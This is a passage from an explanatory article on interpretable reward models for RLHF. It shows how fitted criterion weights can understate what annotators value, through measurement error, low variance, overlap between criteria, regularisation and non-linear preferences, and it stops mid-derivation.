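# Attenuation bias in interpretable reward models: what a small weight on a criterion shows

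## Reward models built from named criteria

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people, or an AI judge standing in for them, would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train language models on qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write many responses and adjust it towards the ones the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces people in this last step, so its errors about their preferences can end up in the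 finished system.

Most reward models output a single score with no breakdown. A smaller group first scores the response on named criteria, such as correctness or coherence, and then takes a weighted sum of those scores. The weights are open to inspection, but they do not necessarily rank the criteria by how much people care about them.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. For example, the prompt might be "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains the scattering of light fully but is repetitive and poorly organized. Response B reads smoothly but leaves out part of the explanation. The annotator picks A, and the dataset gains one row with the prompt, A as the "chosen" response, and B as the "rejected" one.

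A dataset can also hold longer rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and suit the standard statistical models. People also tend to find comparing responses easier than rating them, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the labels get noisy when the two responses are very similar. The labels are judgments that annotators make under particular instructions and often under time pressure. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

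Since the same pair can get different labels from different people, a reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. If A has reward $r_A$ and B has reward $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

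The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

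Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters until the choices in the dataset are as probable as possible under this formula. Using the formula does not require believing that human values are a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the reward as a local approximation of whatever aspects of the responses the annotators were using in that sample. Any later interpretation of the model is subject to the same limit. For example, the same quality could receive different rewards in a model fitted to homework answers and one fitted to condolence letters.

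An ordinary reward model computes its score with what Lambert describes as a small linear head. A language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of internal numbers, its hidden state, and the head multiplies each number by a learned weight and sums the results. These numbers have no names, so a reader can't tell from a large weight which quality of the response affects the score.

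### The same arithmetic with named inputs

An interpretable head keeps the weighted sum and replaces the nameless inputs with criterion scores. Write $s_{A,k}$ for the score of response A on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight of that criterion. With $K$ criteria, the reward is

$$r_A = w_1 s_{A,1} + w_2 s_{A,2} + \dots + w_K s_{A,K},$$

and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(w_1 (s_{A,1} - s_{B,1}) + \dots + w_K (s_{A,K} - s_{B,K})\big).$$

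Suppose the two answers about the sky are scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion. A gets 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence, while B gets 3 and 4. If correctness has a weight of 1.0 and coherence a weight of 0.1, A's one-point lead on correctness adds 1.0 to the gap between their total scores, and its two-point deficit on coherence subtracts 0.2. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69% of annotators would choose A.

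Raising the weight of coherence to 0.5 makes the two criteria cancel, so the prediction for A falls to 0.50. Raising it to 1.0 lowers the prediction to 0.27. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes the predictions but not the order of any pair of responses. For example, doubling the original weights to 2.0 and 0.2 raises the prediction for A from 0.69 to 0.83. The overall size of the weights reflects how predictable the choices are. Their ratio shows how much of one criterion makes up for a lack of another, so a claim that one criterion matters more than another is a claim about the ratio.

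A preference pair does not give this ratio directly. If a grader judges two responses criterion by criterion, those judgments determine which response has the higher total. But as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, knowing only which response won is not enough to recover which criteria it met. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts this among the basic weaknesses of Bradley–Terry training, since the label leaves out both the qualities that decided the choice and their relative importance. Anyone who wants weights from preference data has to infer them from the pattern over many pairs. The most useful pairs are like the one above, in which the response that is better on one criterion is worse on the other.

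### Where the scores and the weights come from

According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default way to combine criterion scores is to sum or average them. Designers may set the weights in the sum by hand, learn them from preferences, derive them from the correlations among the criteria or adapt them during training. The scores can also come from different sources, and four designs cover most of the published work.

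In the first, a prompted language model scores the responses and a regression finds the weights. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 criteria, including factuality, readability and sufficient detail. They then predicted which response people had preferred by fitting a logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry formula above with the score differences as its inputs. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used many more criteria. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is still a weighted sum, but their preferences were rankings from language models rather than people, and rankings require an extension of Bradley–Terry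 called the Plackett–Luce model.

The second design trains a head to predict human ratings, and the designers choose the weights. For HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a model to predict those five ratings and combined three of the predictions, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. They picked the weights that best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, so the 0.45 is not an estimate of how much the annotators valued coherence.

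A third group of researchers let the weights change with the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which predicts ratings on 19 objectives. A second, small network, called the gating network, takes the prompt and outputs non-negative weights that sum to 1. The reasoning is that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a student wants help with algebra. The weight of coherence in such a model therefore depends on the prompt, and a reader who wants a single number has to average over some collection of prompts.

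In the last design, the criteria get their names only after training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state with a few active features from a very large set. It fits a linear head to those features using ordinary preference pairs. Another language model, GPT-4o, then describes features based on the texts that activate them. One feature, with a weight of 0.0008, was labelled "calculations and programming".

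### Reading a weight

Whether the weight of 0.0008 is negligible depends on how large the feature's activations are. The same is true, though less obviously, of weights on scores from 0 to 4, so comparing weights requires knowing how much the scores vary.

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the score. In HelpSteer2, correctness has a mean of 2.96 and a standard deviation of 1.27. Coherence has a mean of 3.64, close to the top of the scale, and a standard deviation of 0.65, so its variance is about a quarter that of correctness. Most of the responses were coherent, so the raters had few differences in coherence to score.

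Standardisation puts such scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A full 4 for correctness becomes 0.82, meaning 0.82 standard deviations above average, and a full 4 for coherence becomes 0.56. Go and colleagues standardised their scores before fitting, so each of their weights describes the effect of one standard deviation. Multiplying a raw-score weight by the score's standard deviation converts it to a standardised weight. In raw points, the HelpSteer2 weights are 0.45 for coherence and 0.8 for correctness, so coherence has a little more than half the weight of correctness. If the model's predicted ratings vary as widely as the human ones, the standardised weights are about 0.29 and 1.02, and coherence has less than a third. Both comparisons are valid, because the raw weights describe the effect of one point on the rating scale and the standardised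 weights describe the effect of a typical difference between responses.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, overall helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.50 with coherence. The correlation with coherence was 0.63 in the older HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues think it likely fell because stronger language models wrote the newer responses, nearly all of which were coherent. That seems right, because a quality that barely varies cannot account for much of the variation in anything else. The correlation could therefore fall even if raters valued coherence as much as before.

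Unlike a correlation, a regression coefficient gives the change in the prediction when one score rises by one unit *and the other scores stay the same*. Muddled answers are often wrong too, so coherence can correlate with helpfulness partly because coherent answers are more often correct. The coefficient of coherence is meant to exclude that part by estimating how the odds of preference change as the gap in coherence grows between answers with the same gap in correctness. In a linear head fitted to preferences, the coefficients are the weights. "Fitted weight" here means one of these coefficients, as opposed to a weight that a designer picked.

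Suppose someone fits such a head to human choices, using standardised scores, and coherence gets a tenth of the weight of correctness. In the model, raising the coherence score by one standard deviation then moves the reward a tenth as far as raising the correctness score by the same amount. The weight is much weaker evidence of how little the annotators care about coherence, because the regression used the coherence score, which may be a poor measure of coherence. If the scorer had assigned coherence scores at random, they would not predict anyone's choices, and the fitted weight would be near zero even if the annotators strongly disliked muddled prose. A scorer that is right some of the time has the same effect to a lesser degree.

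Coherence in particular may be badly scored. In the final HelpSteer2 data, annotators' agreement was 0.79 for correctness and 0.43 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that difference may come from the narrow spread of the coherence ratings. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that leftover measurement error in their item scores can affect the reward estimates. So when coherence gets a tenth of the weight of correctness, the reason may be that people care little about coherence or that coherence is badly scored.

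## What a criterion's weight can mean

A small weight on coherence could mean that people care little about it or that the scorer measures it badly, but there are several other possible explanations. "Care" also needs a definition, because at least five quantities could count as the importance of coherence, and they may differ.

### Five senses of "important"

The fitted weight is the easiest to establish because it is a fact about the model. Anyone can read it from the model's head without knowing what the score measures or what the annotators were thinking.

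The underlying weight is a property of the annotators' judgement, defined as the coefficient that coherence would have if the scorer measured every criterion without error. It cannot be observed directly in a model, so any statement about it is an inference that depends on the scores, the data and the fitting procedure.

Changing the coherence of a response also has a causal effect on preference, which can be larger than the underlying weight implies. If an editor clarifies a muddled explanation, annotators may judge it more correct because its argument is easier to follow. The underlying weight excludes this gain because it is defined with correctness held fixed.

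Importance can also mean the share of the variation in preference that a criterion accounts for. Suppose one point of correctness and one point of coherence each add 1 to the reward, and the two qualities are uncorrelated. If correctness has a standard deviation of 1.2 and coherence one of 0.3, their variances are 1.44 and 0.09, so correctness accounts for 94% of the variation in reward even though annotators value a point of either quality equally.

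Finally, a criterion's weight can mean the importance that people give it when asked. A person may put coherence first in a questionnaire and then choose the muddled but correct answer every time. Stated reasons can also take a form that no weight can represent. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a study by Vijay Keswani and colleagues of how people would allocate donated kidneys, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

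### The inference and its premises

The usual inference goes from the fitted weight to the underlying one. Written out, it looks like this:

1. The fitted weight of coherence is small.
2. The coherence score measures coherence.
3. Coherence varied enough among the responses for its effect to show.
4. Nothing else shrank the weight.
5. So the annotators care little about coherence.

Any of the four premises can fail while the other three hold.

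The first can fail because of units. Suppose length has a weight of 0.002 per token and correctness has a weight of 0.5 per point. If their standard deviations are 200 tokens and 1 point, the standardised weights are 0.4 and 0.5, so length has nearly as much effect as correctness despite its much smaller raw weight.

The second fails when a score consistently measures something else. A scorer meant to rate coherence might instead rate how short the sentences are. If annotators don't care about sentence length, the weight will be small even if they care a lot about coherence. The direction of a scale can also be unclear. Go and colleagues named one criterion "fail-to-consider-individual-preferences", but in their prompt a score of 10 means that the reply *does* take the person's preferences into account. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method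 with these criteria and lists the same scale the other way round, with 10 for a reply that ignores the person's preferences. A weight of −0.05 would have opposite meanings on the two scales.

Toxicity illustrates the third failure. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) scored toxicity in a sample from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human choices between AI assistants' responses. Most scores were close to zero for both chosen and rejected responses. Annotators who rarely see abusive responses have few chances to show how much they mind them.

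Limited variation affects the weight in two ways. It shrinks the standardised weight: a raw weight of 2.0 becomes 0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.05. The raw weight does not shrink, but it becomes imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}\; s_d}$$

for a head with a single criterion and fairly evenly matched responses, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the score difference within a pair. With 1,000 pairs and $s_d = 1$, the standard error is 0.06, and a true weight of 0.5 stands out clearly. With $s_d = 0.1$ it is 0.63, and the same weight could easily come out as zero or negative.

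Some researchers remove criteria whose scores vary little before fitting. Bravansky and colleagues found some of their automatically generated criteria too generic and excluded those whose scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation below 1. This is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but a criterion left out of the head for this reason effectively has a weight of zero, and that zero is not evidence about what people value.

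A criterion can be useful even when its scores look similar for chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra found that adding the toxicity score to a text-based reward model raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 78%. Their model let the added features interact with the text, so toxicity could count in some contexts and not in others. The gain is large for a score that barely varies, and the result would be worth repeating on other data, but it shows why a weak average association doesn't establish that a criterion is useless.

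### Overlap and regularisation

The fourth premise covers everything else that can make a weight small. Random error in the score is one such cause, and the next section derives its effect. The other causes can make a weight small even when every score is perfect.

Criteria often overlap. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among theirs, which is unsurprising when the list includes both "easy to understand" and "easy to read and not too technical". A regression separates two such criteria using the pairs on which they disagree, so if they rarely disagree, there is little data for estimating their separate weights.

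Suppose the score differences on two criteria have a correlation of 0.95, and each criterion has an underlying weight of 0.3. With 1,000 pairs and score differences that have a standard deviation of 1, overlap raises the standard error of each weight from 0.06 to about 0.20. One sample might give weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and the next 0.1 and 0.5. The *sum* of the weights still has a standard error of only about 0.06, so the model can be sure that the two qualities matter together while the division between them is close to arbitrary. Overlap by itself does not pull weights towards zero on average. It makes a small one easy to get by chance. (When the scores also contain random error, weight moves between correlated criteria in a systematic way, which is a separate problem.)

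Regularisation, by contrast, shrinks weights by design. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss minimised during fitting, and this usually improves predictions on new data. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values.

In a linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised scores, two criteria might have unpenalised weights of 0.50 and 0.08. An L2 penalty multiplies both by the same factor. A factor of 0.8 leaves 0.40 and 0.064, with their ratio unchanged. An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from each and stops at zero. Subtracting 0.10 leaves 0.40 and 0, which removes the second criterion from the model even though its effect was real. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way, but the arithmetic is not exact.

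The choice of penalty matters more when criteria overlap. If two criteria have identical scores and a joint effect of 0.6, the L2 penalty favours an even split, because $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$ is less than $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The L1 penalty is the same for 0.3 and 0.3 as for 0.6 and 0. Two analysts with the same data could therefore publish quite different weights for the same criterion.

### Preferences that are not a weighted sum

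With a single weight, each extra point on a criterion also has to add the same amount of reward. Suppose annotators take 2 points of reward off any response with a coherence score of 1 out of 4 and treat scores of 2, 3 and 4 alike. If 4% of responses score 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other three scores, the best-fitting straight line rises by only 0.19 per point. But when two responses are otherwise equal and one scores 1 while the other scores 2, annotators prefer the second 88% of the time. These annotators care a good deal about coherence, but only up to a score of 2, which nearly every response reaches.

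Kitch and Shah looked for such patterns in data where evaluators rated several criteria and then gave an overall rating. Instead of assuming a weighted sum, they made the much looser assumption that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating, and fitted a function to the data under that assumption.

One of their datasets holds 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, with ratings from one to five stars on six criteria. They set the other criteria at three stars and varied service, location or value. Going from one star to two made the largest difference for service, while going from four to five made almost no difference for any of the three. A single weight for service would therefore understate its effect for bad hotels and overstate it for good ones.

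The weighted sum still predicted the overall ratings fairly well. Its mean squared error was 0.245, and the flexible function's was about 12% lower, at 0.217. Most of that error is noise that no function of the six ratings could remove. When Kitch and Shah counted only the error that a better function could remove, the flexible function's was 69% lower. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a head's weights describe the evaluators correctly, because incorrect weights may reduce accuracy only slightly.

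How much one criterion counts can also depend on the scores for the others. In 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reviewers rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other two criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Of all the versions Kitch and Shah tried, a strict weighted sum had the largest error on held-out reviews.

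To get a single figure per criterion, they used Shapley values, which average the predictive gain from adding a criterion over every possible order of adding them. Contribution accounted for 47% of the predictive power, and presentation accounted for the least. Shapley values measure importance as explained variation, and Kitch and Shah note that a criterion can get a low value simply because it is highly correlated with the others.

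They also prove that an uneven sample can make fitted weights put two criteria in the wrong order, even with no noise in the ratings. Suppose a proposal is rated 1 if it is both novel and feasible and 0 otherwise, so that the two criteria affect the rating in the same way. If 50 proposals have both qualities, 40 are only novel and 10 are only feasible, fitting a weighted sum by least squares gives novelty a weight of 0.17 and feasibility a weight of 0.69. Novelty gets the smaller weight because most of the proposals rated 0 are novel rather than feasible.

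The curves for hotel guests and peer reviewers may not carry over to annotators choosing between chatbot answers. For some qualities, even the looser assumption is too strong. If annotators like answers of 200 words and dislike answers of 50 and 350 words equally, longer is better up to a point and then worse, and length can get a weight of zero. Weights can also cancel across people. If half the annotators add 0.5 for each point of informality and the other half subtract 0.5, the fitted weight will be about zero, although all of them care about informality.

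### The same choices with two scorers

Go and colleagues provide an unusually direct check on the whole inference, because they scored the same data with two language models. Their compositional preference models use response length as well as the 13 criteria. They sampled 20,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP, which comes from Reddit posts and replies. They fitted the weights, with regularisation, once to standardised scores from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and once to those from Flan-T5-XL, a smaller Google model.

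They write that a coefficient "indicates the importance" of a criterion for predicting human preference judgements. This claim is about prediction, and their comments on the fitted weights are likewise about which criteria the model relies on. Inferring what people value from those weights requires the premises above.

These are the weights for HH-RLHF. The first column describes what a high score means, which for several criteria is the opposite of what their names suggest.

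| A high score means that the response | GPT-3.5 scores | Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| has enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| is factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| is easy to read, not too technical | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| is long (in tokens) | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| is specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| is not biased ("biased") | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| is relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
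| is easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| takes the context into account ("fail-to-consider-context") | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| is not too long ("too-long") | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| is not repetitive ("repetitive") | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| shows an understanding of the person's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| takes the person's preferences into account ("fail-to-consider-individual-preferences") | −0.056 | −0.042 |

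"Fail-to-consider-context" has the largest weight in the Flan-T5 column. The weight is positive, which is the sensible direction despite the criterion's name, because the prompt defines 1 as a reply that fails to consider the context and 10 as one that takes it into account. The wording may still have confused the scoring model, since it asks whether the reply fails but gives the highest score to replies that don't. If the model reversed the scale on a random quarter of the responses, the weight would fall by roughly half.

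The rank correlation between the two scorers' weights is only 0.27, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent apart from a few criteria, and detail and factual correctness do come second and third for both scorers. Leaving out helpfulness, readability and context raises the correlation to 0.71, but these exceptions include the top criterion for each scorer. Helpfulness falls from first place to ninth when Flan-T5 does the scoring, and context rises from tenth to first.

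Both columns use the same annotators' choices, scored by different models. If the weights showed how much people care about each criterion, the 0.043 would mean that they hardly care about context, while the weight in the other column would mean that they care about it more than anything else on the list. At least one of these readings is wrong, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which.

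Chance differences between samples are unlikely to explain much of this. When Go and colleagues fitted pairs of models to separate halves of the data, the two models in each pair gave similar total rewards. However, the models could give similar totals even if they divided the weight differently among overlapping criteria.

Overlap between criteria probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of weights. Helpfulness, relevance, intent and context all concern whether the response addresses what the person wanted. Their weights add up to 0.35 with GPT-3.5 and 0.43 with Flan-T5. These totals are far closer than the individual weights, so the two heads may reward much the same general quality under different names. Overlap explains the clarity weights less well, because "easy to read" and "easy to understand" add up to 0.25 with GPT-3.5 but almost exactly zero with Flan-T5, where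 one weight cancels the other.

The scores also differ in quality, at least in places. One reply to a question about what one can create with Java programming was the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 gave it the same context score as a correct sentence about climate change that directly answered the question it was given. A few printed examples can't establish how often this happened, but a score that fails to separate such replies would get little weight, however much people valued attention to context.

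A criterion can have a small weight and still be useful for prediction. Helpfulness, for example, has a weight of 0.037 in the Flan-T5 head. Go and colleagues used the Flan-T5 helpfulness score alone to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt. Claude 2, standing in for human judges, preferred the chosen response to a random one from the same set 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the full head with all 14 inputs. Helpfulness has a small weight because the other criteria contain most of what it measures.

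The effect of regularisation is harder to judge. Go and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose between L1 and L2 penalties and to set the strength. It fits the model on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, repeats this for each fifth, and keeps the settings that predict best. Those settings need not give accurate weights. They do not report which penalty was chosen or how strong it was, and the two scorers may have ended up with different ones. None of the 28 weights is exactly zero, so if the penalty was L1, it was too weak to remove any criterion. It could still have taken a few hundredths off each weight, which would hardly change a weight of 0.42 but could remove most of a small one.

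Repetition is the best candidate in the table for a quality that people really do not mind, since its weight is small with both scorers (0.014 and 0.015). Even so, the weights could be small because repetitive responses were rare, because both models were bad at spotting them, or because the penalty shrank both weights. Refitting without a penalty and reporting standard errors would test the last explanation, and the spread of the raw repetition scores would help test the first.

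## How random error in a score shrinks its weight

Random error in the scores is one possible cause of repetition's small weight. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained, in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*, that random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else, and he gave a formula for estimating the correlation without the error. Random error also shrinks regression weights, by an amount that is easy to derive for a single criterion.

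### The derivation

Ratings are simpler than choices, so suppose for now that annotators give each response an overall rating $y$. Coherence is the only scored criterion. Write $x$ for a response's true coherence and $s$ for its coherence score, and measure all three from their averages. Then

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon, \qquad s = x + u.$$

Here $\beta$ is the underlying weight, $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the rating, and $u$ is the error in the score. The error is classical if it averages zero and is unrelated to both $x$ and $\varepsilon$. This means the scorer is no more likely to overrate a coherent response than a muddled one, nor does it favor responses that the annotator liked for other reasons.

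Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in *Introduction and Outline*, a short course that accompanies their textbook on measurement error, derive the result in a few lines. The least-squares slope of $y$ on $s$ is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $s$. (The covariance is the average product of their distances from their means.) In a large sample, the covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(y, s) = \text{Cov}(\beta x + \varepsilon,\; x + u) = \beta\,\text{Var}(x),$$

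because $u$ is unrelated to everything in $y$. The error does add to the variance of the score, which is $\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(u)$. The fitted weight $w$ therefore tends to

$$w = \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(u)}\,\beta = \lambda\beta.$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from true differences. If half the variance is noise, the weight is half what it would be without noise.

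Suppose two responses have a true coherence of +1 and two have −1, and each point of coherence adds a point to the rating, so the ratings are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the scorer marks one response in each pair a point too high and the other a point too low, the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The best-fitting line rises from −1 to 1 as the score goes from −2 to 2, so its slope is 0.5 instead of 1. The reliability is also 0.5, since the true scores and the errors each have a variance of 1.

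Now suppose that the scores are exact and the ratings contain the same errors. The scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the ratings are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The average rating is still 1 for the coherent responses and −1 for the muddled ones, so the slope remains 1. Errors in the ratings move points up and down and average out at each score, whereas errors in the scores move points sideways and spread the same change in rating over a wider range of scores. Hardin and Carroll (2003), in *Measurement error, GLMs, and notational conventions*, show this sideways movement in a simulation with ten points and equal variances for the true values and the errors. The slope was 1.15 with the true values and 0.53 with the noisy ones, close to the half that the formula predicts.

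Some responses with high coherence scores are very coherent, and others are ordinary ones that the scorer overrated. If the scores have a reliability of 0.3, responses that score 2 points above average are truly about 0.6 points above average. Annotators who respond to true coherence will reward them for 0.6 points, but the regression attributes that reward to a 2-point difference in score, so it estimates a smaller weight per point.

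### Why a larger sample doesn't help

More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards the right value. Udny Yule likewise wrote in the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that, for correlations, "no mere increase in the number of observations" can reduce the shortfall.

If the underlying weight is 1.0, the reliability is 0.3, and $x$ and $\varepsilon$ each have a variance of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the estimated weight runs from about 0.26 to 0.34 with 1,000 rated responses. With 100,000, it runs from 0.296 to 0.304. Both intervals are far below the true value of 1.0, and the narrower one could make an analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

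If the underlying weight is zero, then $\lambda\beta$ is zero too, so Carroll and Ruppert point out that the ordinary test for a zero slope still gives false alarms at its stated rate despite random error in the score. The error does reduce the test's power to detect a real effect, so researchers need a larger sample. For a criterion on its own, a weight clearly different from zero is therefore good evidence that the criterion matters, while a weight near zero may only mean that the score is poor. The stated false-alarm rate is not guaranteed for other criteria in the same regression, because their weights can pick up part of what the noisy score misses.

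### How two criteria can change places

Attenuation matters most for comparisons between criteria, because they differ in reliability. Suppose criterion A has an underlying weight of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.3, while criterion B has an underlying weight of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.9. Suppose also that the true scores have unit variance and the criteria are uncorrelated.

| | Underlying weight | Reliability | Fitted weight, raw scores | Fitted weight, standardised scores |
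|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With raw scores, B gets a larger weight than A, although people care two and a half times as much about A. With standardised scores, A gets the larger weight. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, explain the difference for political science, where researchers usually standardise their estimates of qualities such as ideology because these have no natural unit. A score's observed standard deviation includes the noise. For A, it is 1.83 instead of 1, so a one-unit change in the standardised score is a change of 1.83 in the raw score. This offsets part of the shrinkage, and the factor becomes $\sqrt{\lambda}$ instead of $\lambda$.

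Standardising the scores doesn't remove their random error, so the ratio of A's weight to B's is still wrong, at 1.44 instead of 2.5. But it does take more error to make A's weight smaller than B's. If B's reliability stays at 0.9, this happens when A's reliability drops below 0.36 with raw scores, but only below 0.144 with standardised scores.

The same arithmetic limits how much of a small weight random error can explain. Suppose coherence gets a tenth of the standardised weight of correctness. For random error alone to produce this gap between two criteria that people value equally, the coherence score's reliability would have to be a hundredth of the correctness score's. That is implausible for a scorer that works at all, though more plausible when the data are comparisons, because subtracting one score from another removes true variation and keeps the noise.

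### Score differences are less reliable than scores

An interpretable head fitted to preference pairs uses the difference between two responses' scores, so the relevant reliability is that of the difference, $\lambda_d$. The correlation $r$ between the scores of the two responses in a pair will usually be positive, since easy questions tend to get two correct answers and hard ones two wrong answers.

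If each score has variance $V$, the difference has a variance of $2V(1 - r)$. When the errors in the two scores are independent of each other, all of the covariance $rV$ comes from the true scores. The true scores each have a variance of $\lambda V$, so their difference has a variance of $2V(\lambda - r)$. Dividing the second variance by the first gives

$$\lambda_d = \frac{\lambda - r}{1 - r}.$$

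With a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls to 0.33. A score with a reliability of 0.5 might be tolerable for ranking responses to many different prompts, but with a correlation of 0.4, the reliability of the difference is only 0.17. Two answers to the same prompt, often from the same language model, can be so alike that most of the gap between their scores is error.

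Standardising the scores before subtracting them, as Go and colleagues did, gives a factor of $\lambda_d/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Suppose correctness has a reliability of 0.9 and coherence 0.5, and the two scores in a pair correlate at 0.4 on each criterion. The factors are then 0.88 for correctness and 0.24 for coherence. If the fitted weight of coherence is a tenth of that of correctness, its underlying weight is about 37% of that of correctness.

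The formula can also underestimate how reliable the difference between two scores is. A scorer might be unusually strict about every response to a particular prompt, perhaps because the prompt is confusing. That error is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction.

### What the error has to be like

Hardin and Carroll call it a common misconception that measurement error *always* shrinks a slope. The result above assumes classical error, and the error in criterion scores can depart from that assumption in several ways.

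A scale from 0 to 4 rules out classical error in the strict sense, because any error in scoring a response that deserves a 4 must lower the score. If the scorer awards half a point for every true point, the raw weight doubles before noise reduces it. The error may also be related to the preference. For instance, a confident tone might raise both the coherence score and the annotator's opinion of the response, which adds a term to the covariance that can raise or lower the weight.

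A model trained to predict human ratings tends to give scores near the average when it is unsure, so the true rating may equal the score plus an error unrelated to the score. This is called Berkson error, and Carroll and Ruppert note that it leaves the slope of a linear regression unbiased. Dividing a weight by a reliability would then make the weight too large.

Even when the error is classical, reliability depends on both the scorer and the responses. If a scorer's errors have a variance of 0.25, its reliability is 0.8 on responses whose true coherence has a variance of 1, but only 0.5 on uniformly polished responses whose true coherence has a variance of 0.25. For this reason, Carroll and Ruppert warn against using a reliability estimate from another population. In their example, two nutrition studies used the same questionnaire, one with nurses in the Boston area and one with a national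 sample. The amount of error was nearly the same in both, but fat intake varied much more in the national sample. The reported variances imply a reliability of about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample, if each person answered twice.

### From ratings to choices

Having annotators choose between two responses instead of rating them shrinks the weight somewhat further. Let $x$ now be the true *difference* in coherence between A and B, and $s$ the difference in their scores, with reliability $\lambda$. Suppose the annotator picks A whenever $\beta x + e > 0$, where $e$ is everything else that affects the choice. This is the Bradley–Terry model if $e$ follows a logistic distribution, and the probit model if $e$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The probit model gives almost the same predictions and has simpler algebra.

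The score difference gives an imperfect estimate of the true one: $x = \lambda s + v$, where the leftover part $v$ has a variance of $(1 - \lambda)\text{Var}(x)$. Substituting this into the annotator's rule gives

$$\beta x + e = \lambda\beta s + (\beta v + e).$$

In a linear regression, the extra noise $\beta v$ would only scatter the points more widely around the line. In a choice model it also reduces the weights, because their overall size reflects how predictable the choices are. If everything is normally distributed, the probit weight is exactly

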